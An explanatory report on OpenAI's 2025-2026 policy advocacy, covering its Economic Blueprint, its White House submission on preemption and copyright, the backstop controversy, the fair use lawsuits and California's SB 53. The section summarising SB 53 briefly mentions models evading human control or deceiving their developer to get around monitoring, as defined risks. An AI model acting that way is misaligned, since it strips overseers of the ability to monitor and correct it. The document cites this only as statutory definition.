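# OpenAI's policy advocacy in 2025: the Economic Blueprint, the AI Action Plan submission and state AI laws

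## The January 2025 Economic Blueprint and the man who signed it

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent 2025 trying to shape American AI law. It asked the federal government for national rules that would override state AI laws, legal protection for training models on copyrighted work, and help building data centers and the power supply they need. It first combined these requests in its Economic Blueprint, a 15-page document published on January 13, 2025. Chris Lehane, a political strategist who had joined OpenAI the year before, signed the foreword.

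### Preemption and the fight over SB 1047

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. The US Constitution gives federal law priority where the two conflict, and Congress may also bar states from regulating a whole subject. Neither the president nor a federal agency can override state AI laws wholesale without an act of Congress. Congress can replace the state rules with a federal standard or remove them without a replacement, and much of the dispute over AI preemption is about how much federal regulation would accompany it.

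States wrote AI laws because Congress did not. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators that his company and its competitors needed "incredible scrutiny" and proposed that the government license developers of large language models. Congress passed no such law. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, said in KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills* that he would love a single federal law on AI safety, but that Congress had "not even come close" to passing one.

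Wiener introduced his own bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to develop. According to McKay's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California’s AI Safety Bill*, developers would have had to test these models for catastrophic risks before deployment and keep the ability to shut them down.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on August 21. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that the company shared the aim of safe development but wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models, the most capable general AI models at the time. He argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, and that states would weaken the federal effort by competing for the few available experts. He also warned of engineers leaving California and of a "patchwork of state laws", the industry's phrase for many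 differing state AI laws in force at once. He left hiring bias, deepfakes and the building of data centers and power plants to the states.

Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is mostly fair, because although Kwon mentioned the bill's safety protocols and its new state board, he objected almost entirely to California running them rather than to what they would require. He listed three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported, but by his description they dealt with the US AI Safety Institute (the Commerce Department's testing body), research computing and education, so none of them would have put SB 1047's duties on developers.

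Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. OpenAI's staff had split over the bill. Lapowsky reported in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* that a group of employees signed an open letter supporting it, after Kwon told staff they were free to do so.

### Chris Lehane

OpenAI says that it opposed SB 1047 before Lehane officially took over its policy work. He had three decades of experience in political fights. In the Clinton White House, he helped manage the Whitewater scandal. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile from an advocacy group, describes how he and his partner Mark Fabiani overwhelmed reporters with documents instead of withholding them. He later worked on Al Gore's presidential campaign and ran a damage-control consultancy.

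Airbnb hired Lehane in 2015, when cities were starting to restrict short-term rentals. The first large test was San Francisco's Proposition F. Airbnb spent more than $9 million to defeat it, while supporters spent about $1.1 million, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Lehane also mobilized the company's hosts and customers as a voting bloc. Within 17 months, he and his allies had persuaded officials in over 100 localities to retreat from rules that threatened the company, according to the Daily Herald's *Airbnb's Chris Lehane rewriting Silicon Valley's political playbook*.

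Lehane moved to the cryptocurrency industry in 2022 and helped set up Fairshake, a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Fairshake made little effort to explain crypto. A former employee of the crypto exchange Coinbase described its purpose as "hitting politicians where they are most sensitive—reelection", in a New Yorker profile of Lehane that Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024) summarized.

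Lehane advised Altman when OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November 2023, and joined the company early the next year as vice president of public works. By August 2024 he ran global policy. His predecessor, Anna Makanju, had courted officials with briefings and goodwill. Lapowsky found the company much more combative under Lehane, though it is often hard to know which tactics are his. He signed the Blueprint as Vice President, Global Affairs, and by March 2025 the Brunswick Review (2025) gave his title as Chief Global Affairs Officer. *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on one of his memos in November 2026, when he was still policy chief. According to the Revolving Door Project, OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose from just under $1.8 million to nearly $3 million in 2025, his first full year.

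He has been open about his method. In a talk at Amherst College, he said that a company's critics should not be able to take shots at it "without having to pay some type of price", chiefly public exposure of who they are and what they stand to gain. He also brings officials plans that they can adopt as their own. When Congress stalled on preemption, he took such plans to the big states, hoping that matching state laws would amount to a national standard. He described this approach to Politico as "reverse federalism".

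Lehane described much of the Blueprint ten weeks before it appeared. In an interview for *Sam Altman’s political ‘guru’ on the US election* (Albergotti, 2024), he proposed "AI economic zones" and a national policy on power lines, which he compared to Eisenhower's highways. He cited the 1996 Telecommunications Act as a model of both parties choosing to make the US the center of a new industry. He said the whole question was whether "democratic AI" would prevail over "autocratic AI".

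### Cars, China and $175 billion

OpenAI published the Blueprint a week before Donald Trump returned to the White House and announced a national tour to promote infrastructure investment. Nover (2025) noted that Altman had also personally given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

*AI in America*, as OpenAI's Blueprint is formally titled, begins its case with the history of the car. Europeans invented the car, but Britain stunted its own industry with the Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of each vehicle with a flag and limited vehicles to four miles an hour. American officials accommodated cars, states paid for better roads, and Washington built a national highway system. OpenAI concludes that the federal government should do for AI what it did for cars, "preempting a state-by-state tangle of roads and rules".

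The history only loosely supports the Blueprint's lesson about cars. Parliament wrote the 1865 act for steam-powered road locomotives, some twenty years before the first gasoline cars. American states still license drivers and write traffic codes. Congress displaced some state rules on vehicle design in 1966, but did so by imposing mandatory federal safety standards on manufacturers, while OpenAI proposed a voluntary arrangement.

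The Economic Blueprint bases its case for urgency on competition with China. OpenAI estimates that $175 billion in global funds is waiting to be invested in AI projects, and warns that whatever the US fails to attract will flow to projects backed by China and strengthen the Chinese Communist Party. The company gives no outside source for the figure and does not explain why investors who pass over the US would choose China rather than Europe, the Gulf states or another industry.

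### Testing in exchange for preemption

The Economic Blueprint's central bargain appears in a list of federal measures on the security of frontier models. The government would create a "defined, voluntary pathway" for companies that develop large language models to work with federal agencies to design evaluations, have their models tested and exchange information about safeguards. OpenAI argues that the federal government is the right partner because only it can bring in experts with access to classified intelligence on threats. In return, participating companies would gain "preemption from state-by-state regulations" wherever a state rule dealt with the same risks as those agencies.

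Taken literally, this is a narrow request. A state law on hiring bias or deepfakes would still apply. A law like SB 1047 would largely lose its force against any company that signed up, since it dealt with the same catastrophic risks. The company's obligations in exchange are much vaguer. OpenAI does not state whether a model would have to pass the tests, whether anyone would publish the results, or whether a developer that ignored a bad result would lose its protection. Those details determine whether the arrangement would be stronger than the state oversight it replaces or amount only to discussion.

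OpenAI also described its aim more broadly, without mentioning national security as the limit. In the announcement that accompanied the Blueprint, OpenAI (2025) wrote that rules for AI should apply nationwide "rather than in a patchwork of state-by-state regulations". The company included the testing bargain in its March submission to the White House. By October, Lehane was asking for preemption of state laws on "frontier model security and safety" for partners of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, and he acknowledged that this meant working with Congress.

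The Blueprint describes the states as "laboratories for democracy". The phrase goes back to a 1932 dissent in which Justice Louis Brandeis defended a state's freedom to experiment with economic regulation, in that case a law requiring a license to sell ice. The Blueprint instead wants states to experiment with using AI, by trying it out in schools and healthcare, helping their own employees adopt it and supporting local developers. Kwon's 2024 letter, by contrast, had named subjects on which states might legislate.

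OpenAI wants AI companies to build protections against AI-generated child sexual abuse material into every stage of development, stop other developers from using their models to make it, and work with law enforcement. It also wants companies to label all AI-generated audio-visual content with provenance data, which shows where a picture or recording came from. The labels would follow common standards, and large companies would report on their progress. These are sensible practices, and OpenAI writes that it already follows some of them. The Blueprint says companies "should" adopt them but includes no penalty for those that don't. It adds that users ought to bear responsibility for what they do with the tools.

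### The infrastructure requests

OpenAI is far more specific about what government should build or pay for. The Economic Blueprint proposes that local, state and federal authorities create AI Economic Zones with faster permits for solar arrays, wind farms and nuclear reactors. It also calls for federal spending on power and data transmission to rise "dramatically", and for a National AI Infrastructure Highway to connect the regional grids. Government would digitize its paper records for developers to use. Models would keep the ability to learn from publicly available information, a request OpenAI recast in March as a matter of copyright law.

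The last item is "federal backstops for high-value AI public works". OpenAI argues that private markets alone may not fund everything AI needs, so the government could offer purchase commitments (promises to buy a project's output, which make the project easier to finance) and credit enhancements (guarantees and similar measures that reduce a lender's risk). The resulting infrastructure, including new power sources for data centers, would count as a strategic national asset.

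On February 20 OpenAI added workforce proposals to the blueprint. The updated text, *AI in America* (2025), proposes letting families spend tax-favored 529 education savings on training for electricians and construction workers as well as AI researchers, and making it easier for schools to buy AI tools. The passages on preemption and backstops did not change.

Chris McKay, who edits the AI publication Maginative, admired the document and called it a masterclass in corporate influence. But he wrote that *AI in America* spelled out the resources and rules OpenAI wanted from the country while giving "scant detail" on what the company would provide in return. He proposed an enforceable "Promise to America" with job targets, a public share in the returns on public investment, and binding commitments on safety and transparency. The text largely supports his criticism, with one exception. OpenAI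 did suggest requiring AI companies to give public universities "meaningful amounts" of computing power, though it didn't specify a figure.

### What OpenAI meant by a backstop

Ten months later, public money became the most contested part of the program. On October 27, 2025, Lehane (2025) wrote to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He noted that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 while the US had added 51, and he urged a national target of 100 gigawatts a year. He asked the administration to work with Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and AI data centers. He also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees, but these were for manufacturers of products such as transformers, cables and processed metals.

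On November 5, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that a federal guarantee could lower the cost of financing and let the company borrow more. Common Dreams reported that she answered "Exactly" when asked whether she meant a federal backstop for investment in chips. Within hours, she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments.

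The next day Altman wrote, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters," in a post that CIOL (2025) quoted. OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for US semiconductor plants, which he considered a separate matter, and he thought governments might build and own computing capacity for their own purposes. The company expected commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years against annualized revenue of just over $20 billion. If it failed, he wrote, "we should fail", and other companies would carry on. A day later, anonymous administration officials dismissed the idea of a backstop, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

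Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, did not accept the denial. She wrote to the White House on November 18 that OpenAI had sought loan guarantees that could prop up its data center investments. Her claim went further than Lehane's October letter, in which the guarantees were for suppliers. Warren (2026) was more exact in her next letter, to Altman himself, pointing out that he had ruled out guarantees for OpenAI's data centers but not federal loans and guarantees for the AI industry as a whole, from which OpenAI would gain a great deal. The documents support her point. Altman's post did not withdraw the request for a data center tax credit, and in January 2025 OpenAI had asked for credit enhancements for AI infrastructure using the word "backstops", which Friar later had to take back.

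## The March 2025 submission to the White House and what Washington did with it

On January 23, 2025, three days after returning to office, Trump ordered his advisers to write a national AI Action Plan. In February the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what the plan should contain, with comments due by March 15. Officials wanted the plan to "prevent unnecessarily burdensome requirements from hindering private sector innovation", according to a statement quoted in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*.

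OpenAI replied on March 13 with a 15-page submission signed by Chris Lehane. Lehane (2025) opened with quotations from Trump's order and Vice President JD Vance, and presented the main requests as a "freedom to innovate" without burdensome state laws and a "freedom to learn" from copyrighted work. He also gave China more prominence than the Blueprint had in January. A week after the Blueprint was published, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a reasoning model called R1. Lehane considered R1 at best equal to several American models, but took it as a sign that the American lead was narrowing. The word "safety" appears three times in the document, once in the name of a government institute and twice in a sentence about standards bodies and foreign regulators.

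The infrastructure chapter mostly repeats January's requests, but one line is relevant to the later dispute over government backstops. Lehane supported "government offtake and guarantees", an idea he credited to the administration, to attract enough capital to American AI infrastructure. Offtake here means a government commitment to buy computing power. Altman's denial in November did not contradict this, because it covered only guarantees for OpenAI's own data centers.

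### Relief from 781 state bills

By early March 2025, state legislators had introduced "781 and counting" AI-related bills that year, and Lehane proposed a way to give companies relief from them. The Commerce Department would run a single "front door" to the federal government for AI companies, perhaps by "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute. Companies could choose whether to take part. Federal agencies would offer testing on their own secure premises, share classified intelligence on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and check foreign models for back doors. Participants would find it easier to win government contracts and would receive "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security".

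This went further than the January bargain, in which preemption was the only legal protection on offer. Lehane did not name the others.

OpenAI worded its March request for federal preemption of state AI laws as narrowly as the January version. Just Security, a law and policy journal, makes the request sound like a blanket override by grouping OpenAI with Google and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, as supporters of preempting state AI rules that fragment the market. Google asked for preemption of state laws affecting frontier models and did not tie it to a program. Lehane's only example of a state law he objected to was SB 1047, a bill that had been vetoed.

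But OpenAI invited the broader reading. Lehane cited all 781 bills as the problem, although his remedy would have affected only those on frontier model security. He also asked the government to "guarantee" that state legislation would not undermine America's lead, without limiting the request to any subject. The 781 were only proposals, and most bills fail in the legislature.

He acknowledged in a footnote that preempting state laws "will require an act of Congress", which was the main obstacle. The White House could therefore provide only the proposed front door to the federal government, not preemption.

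In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute as CAISI and made it the industry's main point of contact in government for voluntary testing. This was something close to the front door that OpenAI, among several organizations, had wanted. Anthropic, a rival developer, had asked the administration to keep the institute and give it a basis in statute, according to Just Security.

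### Copyright and the race with China

Fair use is the US doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted works without the owner's permission. Judges apply it case by case, weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was used, and the effect on the market for it. They tend to favor a "transformative" use, one that gives the work a new purpose. AI developers copy whole books and articles to train their models, so they rely heavily on fair use. When Lehane wrote, no appeals court had decided whether training qualifies, and the *New York Times* and groups of authors were suing OpenAI over it.

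Lehane's legal argument was that OpenAI's models do not erode the commercial value of copyrighted works, because they learn patterns from the works instead of reproducing them for the public. His strategic argument was that Chinese developers will train on copyrighted data whatever American law requires, and that more data makes better models. If American companies lost fair use while Chinese rivals kept unlimited access, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". He also criticized the European Union for letting rights holders opt out of data mining, arguing that unpredictable access to data hurts small newcomers most.

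In January the same subject had been a single item about learning from publicly available information. In its public summary of the submission, OpenAI (2025) described the copyright proposals as "updates" to the Blueprint and the rest as derived from it. The update was largely one of tone, because the requests themselves were mild. Lehane asked the government to:

- shape international talks on AI and copyright, and try to stop other countries from imposing their rules on American AI companies;
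- assess how much data American companies can get, and whether other countries are restricting it;
- open up more data that the government holds or supports;
- monitor domestic debates and lawsuits, "weighing in where fundamental, pro-innovation principles are at risk".

OpenAI's submission did not request a new statute protecting AI training. Meta went further and asked Trump to declare training fair use by executive order. Platformer reported that OpenAI was also pushing for "a firm declaration", but the submission contains no such request. Lehane complained that the United States does not clearly protect AI training by statute, but he did not ask for one that would. This was probably because OpenAI was telling judges that existing law already protected training, and asking for a new law would have suggested doubt.

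Rights holders objected at once. More than 400 Hollywood figures, including Ben Stiller and Cynthia Erivo, told the White House that AI companies could negotiate licenses as every other industry does. The News/Media Alliance, which represents over 2,000 media organizations, also proposed licensing agreements. Platformer's columnist, who disclosed that he co-hosts a podcast at the *Times*, called it "absurd" to suggest that America would immediately lose to China if it had to pay for data.

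The critics had found a gap in the argument. Without fair use, companies would have to pay for much of their data but would not lose all access to it, and Lehane gave no estimate of the cost. The best reply came later, from outside the company. In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, the law professor Sag (2026) argued that licensing works for concentrated collections such as Reddit's posts but cannot supply the trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, that a leading model needs. If he is right, a licensing rule would shrink the supply of training data as well as raise its price. That would put the companies at a disadvantage of unknown size, but it would fall well short of ending the race.

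The submission's other requests concerned exports and government purchasing. President Biden's AI diffusion rule had sorted countries into three tiers with different access to American chips. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers, admit more countries to the top one, remove that tier's caps on computing power, and continue to exclude China. The Commerce Department instead announced in May 2025 that it was scrapping the rule. On purchasing, Lehane wrote that federal security approval for cloud software took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector. He asked for a faster route, quicker security clearances for AI labs, and money for custom models trained on classified data. In June the Defense Department gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes. It gave Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts of the same size a month later, so OpenAI's contract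 is poor evidence that its submission had any effect.

### The moratorium, the Action Plan and the executive order

Altman argued for a single national standard before the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8, 2025. Two years earlier he had proposed that the government license AI developers, but he now agreed with the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, that requiring approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". He said it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules. When a senator asked about a ten-year "learning period" without state regulation, he said he was not sure what that meant but liked the idea of one light-touch federal approach.

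Within days, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into Trump's budget bill. With some exceptions, it would have stopped states from enforcing laws that regulated AI models or automated decisions. Unlike OpenAI's proposal, the moratorium covered hiring and consumer protection as well as catastrophic risk, and it required nothing of companies in return. OpenAI's executives still made the general case for it in public. In June, Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that the patchwork approach was failing, and Altman said on a podcast that differing state rules would be a mess.

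Republican governors fought the moratorium, as did attorneys general from both parties. Cruz tied the Senate version to federal broadband money and then agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee on a shorter, five-year version, but she withdrew her support a day later. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the measure. The margin was larger than the actual opposition, since Cruz voted for removal once he had lost. OpenAI's proposal of preemption in exchange for testing never came to a vote.

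Trump published the AI Action Plan on July 23. The plan directed federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funds, but it did not preempt state laws and left states free to pass "prudent" ones. Parts of it closely resemble OpenAI's submission, including a role for CAISI in testing frontier models with their developers and in looking for back doors in foreign models. But the White House had received more than 10,000 comments, and many organizations wanted similar things. OpenAI's submission also carried a standard notice that let the government reuse its contents "without attribution", so any ideas borrowed from it would be hard to trace.

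The plan left out copyright. Trump raised it in a speech that day, saying that no AI program could succeed if developers had to pay for every article or book their models learned from. OpenAI, Google and Meta held similar positions.

Late in 2025 Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill and failed. Trump then signed an executive order on December 11. He created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. A state law still stands under the order unless a court strikes it down or the state yields. The order contained nothing like the exchange of testing for preemption that Lehane had proposed again in October, so it is hard to credit OpenAI with designing it.

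### The March 2026 framework and the bills in Congress

The order also told Trump's advisers to draft recommendations for Congress, which the White House published on March 20, 2026 as the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. According to Jones Day's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework*, the administration asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to create no new federal rulemaking body for AI. States would keep their powers to protect children and consumers and to prevent fraud. The proposed preemption was broader than what OpenAI had requested a year earlier, because it was not limited to frontier model security and did not require companies to submit to testing.

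On copyright, the administration said that training on protected works does not break the law, but it advised Congress to leave the question to the courts. That suited OpenAI, which had not asked for a statute. The White House also offered publishers something by suggesting that Congress consider letting rights holders bargain collectively with AI companies without risking antitrust liability.

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft closest in subject to OpenAI's submission. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Law360,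 *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). It would also write existing federal programs into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

By September, Senate negotiators were working on a stricter draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a text that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Both drafts would put binding duties on developers, whereas OpenAI's 2025 proposal was voluntary. By 2026 the company was itself calling for mandatory federal rules. Neither draft had become law by late November 2026.

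### Fair use in court

Courts began ruling on the copyright question three months after OpenAI's submission, in cases against its competitors. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. That same month Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He also suggested that AI could harm authors through "market dilution", in which machine-written works compete with human ones for readers even without copying them. Both judges limited their rulings to the evidence before them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. In May the Copyright Office had concluded that some training would qualify as fair use and some would not. Trump fired the head of the office that month.

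OpenAI's own case is a group of lawsuits by authors, the *Times* and other publishers before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest supporting OpenAI, a brief giving the government's view of a case to which it is not a party. This appears to have been the first time the US government took a position in the AI training lawsuits, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026).

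The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) treats training as highly transformative and separates it from a model's outputs, which may raise different copyright questions. The department warned that license fees would favor the largest technology companies and "legacy media outlets" and put American developers at a disadvantage to foreign ones. It did not repeat OpenAI's strongest claim. In a footnote, it took no position on whether licensing was feasible and wrote that licensing would hamper innovation "whether or not" it posed an existential threat to the industry.

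In the last of his four requests, Lehane had asked the government to monitor litigation and weigh in, as it did in this filing. There is no public evidence that OpenAI prompted the filing, and the White House had already taken the same view of training in March. Sources told Fischer and Flynn (*Scoop*, 2026) that the filing surprised the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office. Sag called it a huge victory for OpenAI but noted that Stein is free to ignore it. In a statement carried by ABC News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026), the *Times* accused the administration of siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies" against creators.

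Both sides then asked Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial. In its September 4 motion in the book authors' cases, OpenAI (2026) argued that its use does not substitute for the books and that the law recognizes neither market dilution nor lost license fees as a harm. OpenAI relied on *Bartz* and *Kadrey* against the *Times*, which answered that the plaintiffs in those cases had not shown that AI outputs competed with their work, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026).

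The first appeals court to rule on AI training gave that answer some support. On September 29 the Third Circuit decided that Ross Intelligence, a defunct startup, had not made fair use of 2,243 case summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Ross had used them to train a competing research service (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*). *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, argues that the court's reasoning threatens companies like OpenAI. The judges emphasized that Ross's product was not generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The decision does not bind a court in New York, but it makes competition between ChatGPT and the newspapers a more important question for Stein.

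OpenAI also argued its case to the public in an October 30 post, which accused the *Times* of seeking "an undeserved payday" and quoted 20 court filings in favor of fair use, including the government's. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, noted that OpenAI mentioned none of the briefs filed for the publishers. The post also left out the Wikimedia Foundation, which thought the training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably was not. It quoted Sag, although his brief formally supported neither side, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. Stein accepted 56 outside briefs on November 6 and had not ruled on fair use by the start of December.

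On December 4 the Second Circuit, whose decisions bind Stein, revived a related claim by the news site Raw Story, which accuses OpenAI of stripping author names, titles and other copyright information from its articles before training on them. A lower court had dismissed the case, but the appeals judges found that Raw Story had a plausible right to sue and should have the chance to amend its complaint. Raw Story (2026) called the ruling a major victory but acknowledged that the court had not decided the merits.

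## OpenAI and California's SB 53, from the 2025 letter to the 2026 reversal

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models, and Scott Wiener wrote a second, narrower bill based on their report. Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI had asked him to let developers satisfy California's rules by joining other frameworks. In August 2026, OpenAI asked the state to make SB 53 stricter.

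### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 makes developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risks but sets no safety test that a model must pass before release. The signed text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. The San Francisco Public Press counted five Bay Area companies in that group: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

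SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

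A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it tests for and responds to dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors and secures its model weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

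Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. But few events count as critical. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model qualifies only if it results in death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can qualify without hurting anyone, but only if it demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

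Developers may not silence or punish employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law, but this protection covers only staff whose job is to deal with the risk of critical incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticized the late amendments that narrowed it. "Illusion" is too strong, since other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower statute. However, that statute mainly protects people who report lawbreaking, and a dangerous model may break no law.

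The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and only from large developers. The law penalizes these developers for failing to publish, report, tell the truth or follow their own frameworks, and sets no fine for deaths themselves. The Public Press therefore misread the law when it divided $1 million by 50 deaths to get $20,000 per life.

### Lehane's letter to Newsom

Lehane sent Newsom the letter *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) on August 11, 2025, while SB 53 was before the Assembly. The letter never mentions the bill by name. Lehane asked California to treat frontier developers as compliant with the state's requirements when they "sign onto a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU Code of Practice, or enter into a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. Developers can voluntarily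 sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Lawyers call it deemed compliance when a company is treated as obeying one law because it has committed to something else.

OpenAI would have qualified on either ground, since it had announced the week before that it would sign the Code and had already agreed to let CAISI evaluate its models. Its appeal to EU rules was new. In March it had complained to the White House about state laws modeled on those rules, but five months later Lehane offered an EU framework as a substitute for a state law.

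Lehane's proposal would have made the most difference to a developer that had only a CAISI agreement. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue lets CAISI test whether its new model can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and then releases the model. Under SB 53 as Newsom signed it, the company has to report critical incidents to the state and publish its safety framework, a summary of its own risk assessments and their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The proposal would have exempted it from all of these requirements. CAISI doesn't have to publish its findings, some of which may be classified. The company might still have released a system card, the report on capabilities and risks that leading developers usually publish with a model, but it could have omitted anything it wanted. California also could not have penalized the company for abandoning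 its own safety framework.

Signing the Code would have meant more work for a company, because signatories must write a safety framework and a report on each model. But they don't have to publish these documents in full, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out.

### The arguments over deemed compliance

Lehane argued that the Code already imposed requirements "similar to many being contemplated in California", so the state would be making companies do the same work twice. He also argued that federal agencies can carry out reviews that "a state simply cannot do", since some tests require classified information. He urged Newsom to exempt smaller developers from rules that large companies could bear more easily. OpenAI (2025) made the same point in a post published the next day: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."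 Lehane also warned against creating an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, the 1970 law that many people blame for the state's housing shortage.

The argument about duplication has some merit, since a developer that has written a safety framework for European regulators gains little from writing another for California. But SB 53 would have added little work for that developer. Most of the remaining work was publishing what it had already written, and publication was the main thing the public stood to lose.

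*The Safe Harbor Trap*, a Substack critique by nomadsvagabonds, accused Lehane of calling his proposal harmonization when it was substitution. Harmonizing two sets of rules means aligning their definitions and paperwork while each government keeps its power to enforce. Lehane's version would have left California with nothing to enforce against a company that had signed a different agreement. His wording makes this worse, because a developer would have qualified by signing the Code, even without following it.

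Under SB 53, developers assess their models and tell the public what they found. Lehane was right that California can't test models against classified intelligence, but the law doesn't require the state to do so, and CAISI can test the same models without any conflict.

His concern for small firms was largely out of date. When he wrote, the bill's main duties already applied only to developers with more than $100 million in revenue, and legislators soon raised that threshold to $500 million. Smaller companies that train frontier models still have to publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but they face no civil penalty under the act if they don't.

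Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, objected to the letter on different grounds. He called it "very disingenuous" for OpenAI to defer to federal leadership when it had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation. That complaint is slightly unfair, since the Blueprint and the March submission had proposed a federal arrangement, though a vague and voluntary one. Brundage also suspected that OpenAI's real aim was to "make the number of bills go down", according to Transformer. Transformer also quoted a private post by an OpenAI employee who was "concerned about the vibes of what we've been putting out".

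### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic also preferred federal rules but endorsed SB 53 in September, days before it passed. Its co-founder Jack Clark had told Congress that if an accident happened without a federal framework in place, "extreme over-regulation" would follow. The company had given Wiener's staff technical assistance, according to the Public Press, and was the only leading developer to support the bill publicly.

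Lehane wrote before the Legislature narrowed the bill in late August and early September, and Anthropic endorsed the narrower version. By then, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators had dropped the annual independent audits planned from 2030, reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. The committee's list of opponents includes several technology trade groups but not OpenAI, which never formally opposed the bill by name.

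### The Encode subpoena

Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, was one of the bill's sponsors. On October 10, 2025, less than two weeks after the signing, its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home one evening in August and served him with a subpoena from OpenAI. It demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had also subpoenaed Encode. Calvin had kept quiet until October to avoid distracting from the bill. He believed OpenAI was using co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

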